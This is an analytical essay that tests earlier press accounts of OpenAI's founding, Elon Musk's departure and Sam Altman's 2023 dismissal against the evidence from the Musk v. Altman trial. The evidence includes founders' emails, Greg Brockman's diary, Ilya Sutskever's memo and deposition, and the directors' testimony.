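Apart from Hao's work, three groups of earlier accounts matter most. The New York Times's articles of December 2023 and March 2024 on Altman's removal relied largely on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal's article of March 2025 came from Hagey's research for her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, which appeared two months later. Altman cooperated with the book, but its account of the boardroom also depended on unnamed sources.

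The New Yorker's investigation had more documents behind it. Farrow said that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, obtained over 200 pages of documents and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Tech Brew identified the main documents as Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", which presents the claims as allegations rather than established facts.

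The New Yorker published its article on 6 April 2026, nearly three months after the court unsealed the January documents. If Farrow and Marantz took a detail from the court files, its later appearance at trial confirms only that they copied it correctly. The Times and Journal published their accounts before Sutskever's deposition, so they could not have copied from it, which makes it a better check on their accuracy.

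Trial testimony may not independently confirm the earlier reporting. Few people were present for the events of 2022 and 2023, and some of those who testified may have been the reporters' unnamed sources. If so, their testimony shows that the reporters quoted them accurately and that the sources were willing to repeat their claims under oath, but it doesn't add another witness. Similarly, a leaked memo that later becomes an exhibit shows that the reporter had a real document, but the memo's author is still the only person making the complaint.

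Murati's charge about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in The New Yorker before she testified. McCauley agreed in her deposition that the episode was one of the reasons for Altman's dismissal, but explained that "we saw screenshots to that effect", so she was describing documents the board had seen, not a conversation she had heard. If the screenshots came from Murati and The New Yorker relied on the same material, the accounts from Murati, McCauley and the magazine all go back to one exchange between Murati and Altman.

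McCauley's testimony confirms that the directors knew of the charge before they acted. But confirming the charge itself would take another witness with direct knowledge, such as the lawyer whose view Altman was supposedly repeating. The screenshots could be better evidence than either woman's memory if they show Altman's own words.

### Supported, added to, contradicted or untested

Most articles about OpenAI contain dozens of claims, and the trial may confirm one without addressing another, so it is fairer to judge each claim separately than to judge the whole article. For example, "Murati complained about Altman" and "Altman lied to Murati" are separate claims, and the first is much easier to support. Each claim can receive one of four verdicts.

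- Supported: An exhibit or sworn testimony agrees with the claim. If the evidence comes from the same person or document as the earlier account, the support is weaker.
- Added to: The trial record leaves the claim standing and supplies an important detail that the earlier account lacked. Brockman's diary does this for accounts of the 2017 negotiations that relied on the founders' emails.
- Contradicted: An exhibit or sworn testimony conflicts with the claim. The payment records contradict any article that repeated Musk's figure of $100 million as fact. When the conflict is only with a witness's memory, the article may still be right.
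- Untested: The trial record has no useful evidence either way, often because the lawyers had no reason to raise the subject or the judge kept it out. This does not count against the reporter. WilmerHale's findings about Altman's dismissal belong here, because the jury never got to examine them.

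## Does the record support earlier accounts of OpenAI's founding and of Musk's departure?

Accounts of OpenAI's first years can be checked against the emails in which the founders argued and the notes Brockman took. Reporters had told the story several times before the trial, including in Hao's February 2020 profile. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) described Musk's departure, citing eight people familiar with it. Hagey and three Wall Street Journal colleagues covered the same events in a February 2025 article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Hao told the story again that May in *Empire of AI*.

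Hao's profile and Semafor's article were published before OpenAI first released founders' emails, in March 2024. They are therefore better tests of earlier reporting than the Journal's article, which cites emails from the court files for much of its account of 2017.

### When the founders began to doubt that a nonprofit could pay

Semafor dated OpenAI's money trouble mostly to 2018. It reported that the nonprofit could not pay for supercomputers after Musk stopped giving, and that the cost of staying competitive became even clearer to some staff that autumn. The Journal dated this realisation to 2017, and the trial exhibits support that date.

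Musk's earlier doubts about the nonprofit structure concerned incentives and urgency rather than funding. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. He objected to paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman then ran, because it "muddies the alignment of incentives". In another email that month he proposed a pure charity. By December 2016 he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake, citing a lack of urgency. When Altman warned in February 2016 that OpenAI would need more than he had budgeted, the founders turned to larger donations, and Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. By August 2017 he had given about $31 million.

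The change came in the summer of 2017. On 12 July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. The next day Brockman told Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August an OpenAI program beat leading human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Brockman testified that the win convinced everyone that computing power was the key resource and that donations would not buy enough of it. Zilis noted that month that Brockman and Sutskever hoped to start by raising well over $100 million. The nonprofit's revenue for all of 2017 was about $33 million.

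The record supports the claim from mid-2017 onward, but the founders were worried about future bills rather than current ones. In November 2017 Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" right then. The founders may also have had another donor in Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky disliked the move to a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

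### Musk's bid for control

Semafor reported that Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and offered to take control and run it himself, and that he left after Altman and the other founders refused. Semafor's sources were right that Musk wanted control and that his co-founders refused. But the fight over control took place in August and September 2017, and by early 2018 Musk was arguing for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so the account either has the wrong date or combines two episodes.

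TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the for-profit plan. Her August 2017 notes for Musk set out what Brockman and Sutskever would accept. Musk could give more time and have more control, or less of both, but not less time and more control. Their one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad" agreement that power would be spread out after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go start a company.

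Musk and the other founders disagreed less about ownership than about control. OpenAI has said that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, and Zilis described him in a text on 4 September as fairly immovable on 50% to 60%. But that month Birchall sent Musk a table that Birchall described as Brockman and Sutskever's own proposal. It gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Brockman and Sutskever were apparently willing to let Musk own most of the company if they could limit his power over it.

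Musk said his control would be temporary, writing on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors to a board that would grow to 12 or 16, and he called 25% influence his minimum. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control later. Zilis's notes make this believable, since the others had asked for such a guarantee and Musk had answered with irritation. Musk testified that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share of the for-profit should reflect that.

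Musk was not insisting on a charity at this point. On 15 September, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation on Musk's instructions, to be the new OpenAI. Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on it, "as I promised Greg and Ilya".

Five days later Sutskever sent Musk an email headed "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. It said that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, to work with him, but that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge, and this made them doubt that he would ever give up control. He had long feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear and thought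 it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could create one. Musk wrote that discussions were over. He told them to leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying.

All of that was public by the end of 2024. Brockman gave jurors a less familiar account of a meeting in late August 2017. TechCrunch reported that Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla for Musk, who had just given his co-founders cars. When Musk heard that the others would not give him control, he sat and thought for several minutes, said "I decline", and stormed around the table. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk picked up the painting, started to leave, and turned to ask when the others would be leaving OpenAI.

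News reports of this testimony differ on what angered Musk. TechCrunch and eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* said it was being refused control, while LBC reported that he disliked an equity structure under discussion. eNCA also wrote that Brockman had accused Musk of physically threatening him, but the words it quotes describe only what Brockman feared.

The story comes from a defendant, but emails support part of it. LBC reported that Musk left saying he would withhold new funding. In an August email exchange, Birchall told Musk that he had held back the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk told him to keep doing so. Musk's motive for offering the cars is less clear. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports Brockman's testimony that "it felt like he was buttering us up", whereas Musk had written in July that he was offering them in appreciation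 of the team's work. These accounts could both be true. The two sides kept negotiating for weeks after the meeting, so it was not the final break.

The donation emails also contradict Semafor's report that Musk's payments stopped after he left. His regular donations stopped about six months before he left, and he kept paying rent on the office until 2020. Semafor also put his contributions at $100 million, the inflated figure that Musk had posted nine days earlier. Hao's book came closer, giving $45 million according to the blogger Wink's notes on it.

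### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

OpenAI says Musk began pressing for a merger with Tesla after the September break. Brockman's notes of 6 November show that the founders were already considering it. He wrote that they would most have liked a for-profit of their own, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

At the end of January 2018, Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded the exchange to Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to work on Tesla's computer vision. Karpathy replied that OpenAI was burning cash. He said that becoming a for-profit would probably bring in investment, but that building a product would pull people away from research. He thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Under his plan, OpenAI would help Tesla finish its self-driving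 system, and the extra car sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was right, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of matching Google.

At trial Altman discussed text messages in which Musk also tried to recruit him. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, told Altman that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this", Lopatto reported. Teller added that Musk would build a stronger AI team at Tesla however the talks turned out, which Altman described as "a lightweight threat". The offer came a few months after the two men fought over who would lead OpenAI, so their relationship was more complicated than a feud.

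The Tesla proposal is awkward for Musk's lawsuit because he himself wanted to put the charity inside a listed company. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever had seen the problem when they objected to buying a chip start-up through Tesla because Tesla has a duty to maximise returns for its shareholders.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He and OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla, but Semafor reported that few people at OpenAI believed this. The conflict was real. When Musk hired Karpathy in June 2017, he wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In February 2018 he told Zilis that Tesla would actively try to move three or four more people over from OpenAI. Zilis had asked whether to stay friendly with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself, and Musk told her to stay "close and friendly". Brockman testified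 that she was "proxy Elon in some ways". This evidence fits poorly with Musk's description of himself as a donor whom OpenAI's leaders kept uninformed.

Musk's stated reason for leaving also has some support. In November 2018 he wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to "muster the resources" to counter Google and had decided to try through Tesla. He had no obvious motive to mislead Newell.

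Musk did leave after the others refused him control, but that doesn't fully explain his departure. After the trial, Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* gave this short account. Hao's book seems to have been closer to the documents. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* summarises her explanation as mainly a power struggle with Altman, along with a disagreement about OpenAI's direction. The trial record supports the claim about control and also shows five months of argument about money, Google and Tesla before Musk left.

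### Did Altman win over Brockman and Sutskever?

According to the Journal's article, Altman convinced Brockman to back him over Musk, and Brockman then "reeled in" Sutskever. Wink's notes on Hao's book say only that Brockman and Sutskever chose Altman as their preferred leader. A book excerpt published by Big Think leaves both men out and focuses on Altman, who did not want to work for Musk and imagined that most of his recruits wouldn't either.

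Brockman and Sutskever eventually sided with Altman, and Brockman testified that Musk and Altman had been competing for their support. But on 20 September 2017 both had doubts about Altman. In the part of their email "Honest Thoughts" addressed to him, they said that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They also asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The Verge interpreted the exchange as Musk and Altman more or less on one side and Brockman and Sutskever on the other. Zilis told Musk that month that Altman, in turn, had lost a lot of trust in the pair, had found their messages childish at times, and was planning ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

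The same email contains the best evidence for the Journal's version. Brockman and Sutskever called Altman a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk and admitted they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI "while Sam stood his ground". Altman apparently changed their minds about Musk's control before they trusted Altman in other respects.

By November, Altman was very accommodating to Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In Brockman's notes from November 6, Altman tells them that he would prefer to keep Musk involved, but that his own views matter little compared with "making you guys fully happy". Altman testified that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" over their shares.

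Brockman may not have needed much persuading. In his diary he asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and whether he wanted to be one of "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", as Big Technology quoted it. He also listed Musk's fame, money and good sense of what to work on as advantages. He was harsher in court, saying that Musk "did not and does not know AI".

The record supports the outcome the Journal described, but does not show whether Altman persuaded Brockman first and Brockman then brought in Sutskever. Such conversations often leave no emails, and the letter Brockman and Sutskever wrote together does not show which of them was persuaded first.

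### Public ideals and private plans

In 2020 Hao described "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and how OpenAI worked in private. She thought competition and the need for money had weakened its ideals over time. The emails support her on openness, but they show that the gap began earlier than she thought.

While drafting the December 2015 announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI's lack of financial obligations would let it focus on "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible". Musk said the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The next month, Hassabis complained to Musk that open-sourcing AI was dangerous and not a cure-all. Musk passed this on, and Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk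 replied, "Yup."

Sutskever was answering a warning about safety, and planning to be less open later is not the same as lying. OpenAI's articles of incorporation were worded more carefully than its publicity and committed it only to "seek to distribute" the technology for public benefit "when applicable". Still, people who read the announcement would have had little reason to expect that the founders planned to share less as the work became more important. Musk agreed to that plan within a month of the launch, though his lawyers later complained to the jury that OpenAI had failed to release its technology openly. The trial did not reveal this exchange, which OpenAI had published in March 2024.

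The emails from before the launch show both public spirit and rivalry. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. "Agree on all," Musk answered. The exchange gives some support to Hao's later view that OpenAI showed hints from the start of what it would become, although Altman also wrote in the June email that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

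Once money became the issue, both sides thought about how a change of structure would look. In the September 2017 call about moving to a for-profit structure, Musk said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Both men may have believed in the mission, but they also valued it as a way to win people over, which is close to what Hao alleged. When Birchall saw the terms for investors in August 2018, he called them "pretty plain vanilla" and doubted that they fitted the story of a noble cause that was not meant to make money.

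### Two readings of Brockman's diary

Brockman's entries of 6 November 2017 are the strongest evidence that OpenAI's founders kept their plans from Musk in particular. Musk's lawyers argued that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", and quoted Brockman's line that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. In the longer passage that OpenAI published, Brockman adds that they also want to get back to work and that it is "not super clear how we get there". Earlier in the notes, Sutskever had said he could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman was recording a preference rather than a decision, since he later ranked a for-profit first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

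The lawyers also quoted Brockman's line "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", after which he wrote that if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's side read this as worry about concealment. OpenAI says Musk had asked for a commitment with conditions, including two more board seats for him and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for a time. By its account, they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert. OpenAI has the better reading of these lines, because Brockman was working out how to avoid telling a lie.

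OpenAI's explanation does not cover the rest of Brockman's entry. He went on to draft what he and his colleagues would tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. A few lines later he wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out." OpenAI says Musk knew about the preference for a for-profit, and his own emails from that summer support this. But Brockman thought they had not been honest about wanting a for-profit "just without him".

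Altman looks inconsistent as well. On 20 September he replied to Musk's ultimatum, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Less than seven weeks later, according to Brockman's notes, he told the other two that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". He may have changed his mind, and the notes are not a transcript.

Some coverage before the trial went further than the diary does, such as 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. Brockman and Sutskever did discuss removing Musk from the board, but nobody forced him out, and the notes record Altman saying he would like Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war".

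Musk's lawyers relied most on a question Brockman had asked himself in his diary during the talks: "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that he had been considering whether he would be satisfied with his working life. Molo asked why he had not given $29 billion of his stake to the charity, and brought up a $100,000 donation that Brockman had promised OpenAI and never made. Brockman answered that the nonprofit now held more than $150 billion of equity because of what he and his colleagues had built. The diary shows that he thought about getting rich in 2017, but it does not show that money decided the matter for him.

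Musk's claim that the others deceived him is weakest for the period after he left. Altman sent him the investors' terms in August 2018. In December Musk told the founders that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI showed him its announcement of the for-profit arm. The company says his only comment was that it should make clear he had no financial interest in the arm.

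The record therefore supports Hao's claim that OpenAI's private plans diverged from its public ideals, and shows that this was true of Musk as well. Her more specific allegations about secrecy and image control inside OpenAI in 2019 remain largely untested, because most of the emails and diary entries about the founders' plans date from 2015 to 2018.

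## Does the record support earlier accounts of why the board removed Altman?

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 gave the public little more than one phrase about candour, so reporters had to look elsewhere for the reasons. Some concluded that the board acted because OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Others concluded that it acted because of how Altman treated colleagues and directors, and above all because the directors believed he lied to them.

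### Two explanations before the trial

The earliest explanation for Altman's removal was a conflict over safety. The day after the dismissal, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that Altman had been pushing OpenAI to become the premier business in AI, and that some employees saw this as a betrayal of its mission. On 19 November, Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. They traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. By Hao's account, ChatGPT's success drove apart two groups of employees, one that wanted to build on it with more products and another that feared advanced AI could threaten humanity and saw the public's unexpected and sometimes abusive uses of ChatGPT as a reason to slow down. Altman and Brockman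 leaned towards products, while Sutskever leaned towards caution.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2023) thought the article "strongly supports the theory" that this disagreement caused the dismissal. Hao was more careful. When Hendrix (2023) asked her in *The Saga at OpenAI* on 22 November whether anyone yet knew exactly why the board had fired Altman, she answered, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She could not say whether Sutskever had started the effort to remove him or only delivered the message. But in the same interview she described the board as acting on the clash between the leaders, which helps explain why readers took the background she gave as the cause.

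The explanation that the board removed Altman because of his conduct emerged soon after. By December 2023, newspapers were reporting that senior employees had complained to the board about his behaviour. The New York Times spoke to more than 25 people for an article that month, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, which described leaders who "sniped and turned on one another". In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter and had reached the point where they could not believe what Altman told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

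Hagey's Wall Street Journal article of March 2025 focused on Altman's conduct. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises the article, listing Murati's complaints about years of dysfunction, Sutskever's files on Altman's alleged lies, and Altman's failure to tell the directors about a test that Microsoft had run in India. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi called Hagey's article by far the best-researched account and thought it answered most of the important questions. He had long dismissed the claim that fear of AI led to the firing as a false story spread largely by Altman's allies.

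Hao's later account combines both explanations, presenting Altman's conduct as the complaint and safety as a large part of why it mattered. Her emphasis had changed since 2023, but she kept her original theme. The extract from her book that The Atlantic published in May 2025 draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the passages in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, by mid-2023 Sutskever was spending half his time on safety and talking about a bunker for OpenAI's core scientists. He had also come to think that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and "eroding any chance at making sound AI-safety decisions". Fortune (2025) quotes his remark that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

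### What Toner and McCauley told the jury

Toner and McCauley both testified by video that the board removed Altman because of his conduct. Toner said the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight, with "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. One starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide in Toner, and what he and Murati said strengthened worries the directors already had.

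McCauley's testimony, which jurors watched on 7 May, was similar. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she spoke haltingly and seemed nervous. She described "buckets of concerns", which included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She added that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Her account of the culture is secondhand, but she could speak from her own experience about losing trust in what Altman told the board.

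At least one concrete example supports the charge of manipulation. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley knows firsthand what she wanted, but her testimony is weaker evidence of what Altman told the other director.

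According to Sutskever's deposition, Altman was not alone in wanting Toner to leave the board. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. The directors objected to how Altman tried to get her to leave.

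The directors also complained that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT before its release. Field lists this among the alleged lies and omissions behind the dismissal, alongside OpenAI's safety processes and Altman's ownership of its startup fund. Toner had made the complaint publicly two years before the trial, so the trial record supports the earlier reports without adding much. Failing to inform the board is also a less serious charge than lying to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought it worth the board's time. But the directors were supposed to put safety ahead of profit, and it is hard to see how they could do so if they learned about a public release from Twitter.

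Both explanations include the launch of ChatGPT. Hao and Warzel say it started the fight over how fast to sell AI, while the directors saw it as an example of something Altman did not tell them about.

The directors' testimony matches the reason they gave at the time, which makes it less likely that they reshaped their account in the two and a half years that followed. In a statement on Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the dismissal, the board said that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it gave no examples. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, and Altman told the jury that the board had told him little more than that he had been less than forthcoming, as Quartz (2026) reported.

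### The Sutskever memo

The most detailed statement of the case against Altman is Sutskever's 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever confirmed in court on 11 May that he wrote the memo. He testified for only about an hour, so most of what the public knows about how he compiled it comes from his October 2025 deposition, and jurors may not have heard all of that deposition.

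In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he had been discussing Altman with the three outside directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent his finished memo about Altman only to those three, using disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

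The memo's examples are mostly about management. One section is titled "Pitting People Against Each Other". Another alleges "subtle retaliation" after Murati criticised Altman. In a third example, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman would neither accept nor reject his conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. This complaint is about indecision and hardly amounts to an accusation of lying. The memo also accuses Altman of lying about a safety review, and that part does relate directly to caution.

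Reports differ on how long Sutskever had been building his case. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) said he had gathered evidence for about a year, and Seetharaman later wrote that he had collected examples for more than a year. Bloomberg reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In the deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for "at least a year", but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him had not seemed feasible. He also said he collected the supporting screenshots after the directors asked for them. The safest conclusion is that he had wanted Altman out for a year or more and had gathered examples during some part of that time.

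Either way, Sutskever already had doubts about Altman a year before the dismissal, when OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT or was only just doing so. This is a problem for the simplest version of the safety explanation, because his doubts came before the commercial rush that Hao and Warzel described. He and Brockman had also questioned Altman's judgment, in milder terms, in a September 2017 email. The success of ChatGPT may have made Sutskever's doubts more urgent.

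### How much Sutskever knew at first hand

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever where each item in the memo had come from. He usually named Murati, and said that most or all of his screenshots came from her, including one showing text messages between Altman and Brockman.

Some of the memo's claims had passed through more than one person. It said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not check that with Brockman. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue in the dispute over the safety review, or to Diane Yoon, who the memo said had been at meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why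 he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether anyone had.

Sutskever conceded that he had thought he knew Altman's position on the safety review but realised in hindsight that he knew it only "through secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and he called secondhand knowledge an invitation to investigate further. He was admitting that he had not checked the charges, but he did not withdraw them. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

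At least one charge came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he had seen that as lying, but his lawyer objected before he could answer. The exchange does not establish whether Altman was being dishonest or clumsily trying to avoid a quarrel.

The memo is therefore good evidence of what Sutskever believed and of what the directors read before they acted. Its case that Altman lied to his executives depends heavily on documents that one person collected. The directors' complaint that Altman was not candid with *them* does not rest on the memo, because they had dealt with him directly.

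Sutskever had conflicting interests. He testified that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so he had good reason not to damage its chief executive. But he also runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he helped the defence as well, since he knew of no special promises to Musk. He blamed his fellow directors for rushing the dismissal, for inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", and his criticism of both sides makes him a little easier to believe.

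The deposition is also an unusually direct check on Hagey's reporting, because Eddy read Sutskever sentences from her Journal article. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement. He explained that he had wanted a majority of directors who were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures had produced. Hagey had also written that he expected employees to cheer the news. He said he had expected no strong feelings either way, although Hagey was right that the reaction surprised him. He had not spoken to Hagey for the article, so when he agreed with it he was not just repeating what he had told her.

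### Altman's answer

Musk's lawyers questioned Altman for hours about his alleged deceptions, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman rejected what the eight witnesses cited by Molo, including Musk, had said about him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, adding that he did not think he misled people in business. He spoke about the dismissal with some emotion, saying, "I had poured the last years of my life into this."

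The number eight overstates how much independent evidence there was. Musk was suing Altman. Murati, Sutskever and Toner, whom Axios named among the former OpenAI figures Molo relied on, described overlapping events, and Sutskever got much of his information from Murati. Their accounts are stronger evidence than one person's word, since Toner had her own dealings with Altman, but weaker than three independent reports of the same fault would be.

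Other witnesses defended Altman's honesty. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that "in all of my direct experiences" Altman had been honest with him. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, called him "forthright with me and the other board members". Both men still worked with Altman, and Taylor could speak only about the period after the dismissal. Neither contradicts Toner or McCauley, because Altman could have been straightforward with one person and evasive with another. Murati made a similar complaint, that he told different people opposite things.

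OpenAI's lawyers also relied on the staff letter demanding Altman's return. The letter shows that most of the company preferred Altman to the board that had dismissed him, but it is weaker evidence of his honesty, since few signers had seen his dealings with the directors. The signers criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". People signed for different reasons. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and the former safety employee Rosie Campbell told jurors that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Hao had reported that some employees worried about losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares.

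OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's side had turned to "character assassination" instead of showing evidence for its claims. He had a point, since whether Altman was candid with his directors in 2023 has little to do with whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust years earlier. But the accusation that Altman was not candid can still be true, and three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had now made it under oath.

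The evidence at trial shows that those directors distrusted Altman and could name their reasons, but it does not show that he intended to deceive them. Showing that would require examining particular statements, with testimony from someone who could say what Altman knew when he made them.

### Caution and conduct together

The record clearly supports the accounts that the board removed Altman because of his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all gave this as their reason, and the board's statement of 19 November 2023 agrees with them. The WilmerHale investigation also supports this explanation. When it ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI and the directors who fired Altman therefore agree that he had lost the board's trust, but they disagree about whether he deserved to.

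But the witnesses linked safety to their other concerns. Sutskever testified that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone reach a "grand goal", and Reuters reported that he included creating safe AGI in that goal. His testimony closely matches what Hao had reported a year earlier about his state of mind, and it supports her later account better than the earlier picture of a fight between two factions. McCauley said that doubts were growing about the nonprofit's oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

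Murati made the same connection in a text message to Altman in the early hours of Monday 20 November 2023. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was summarising other people's views in a crisis, but she had no reason to frame them for a jury. "Hand on agi" also closely resembles the remark about the finger on the button that Hao later attributed to Sutskever.

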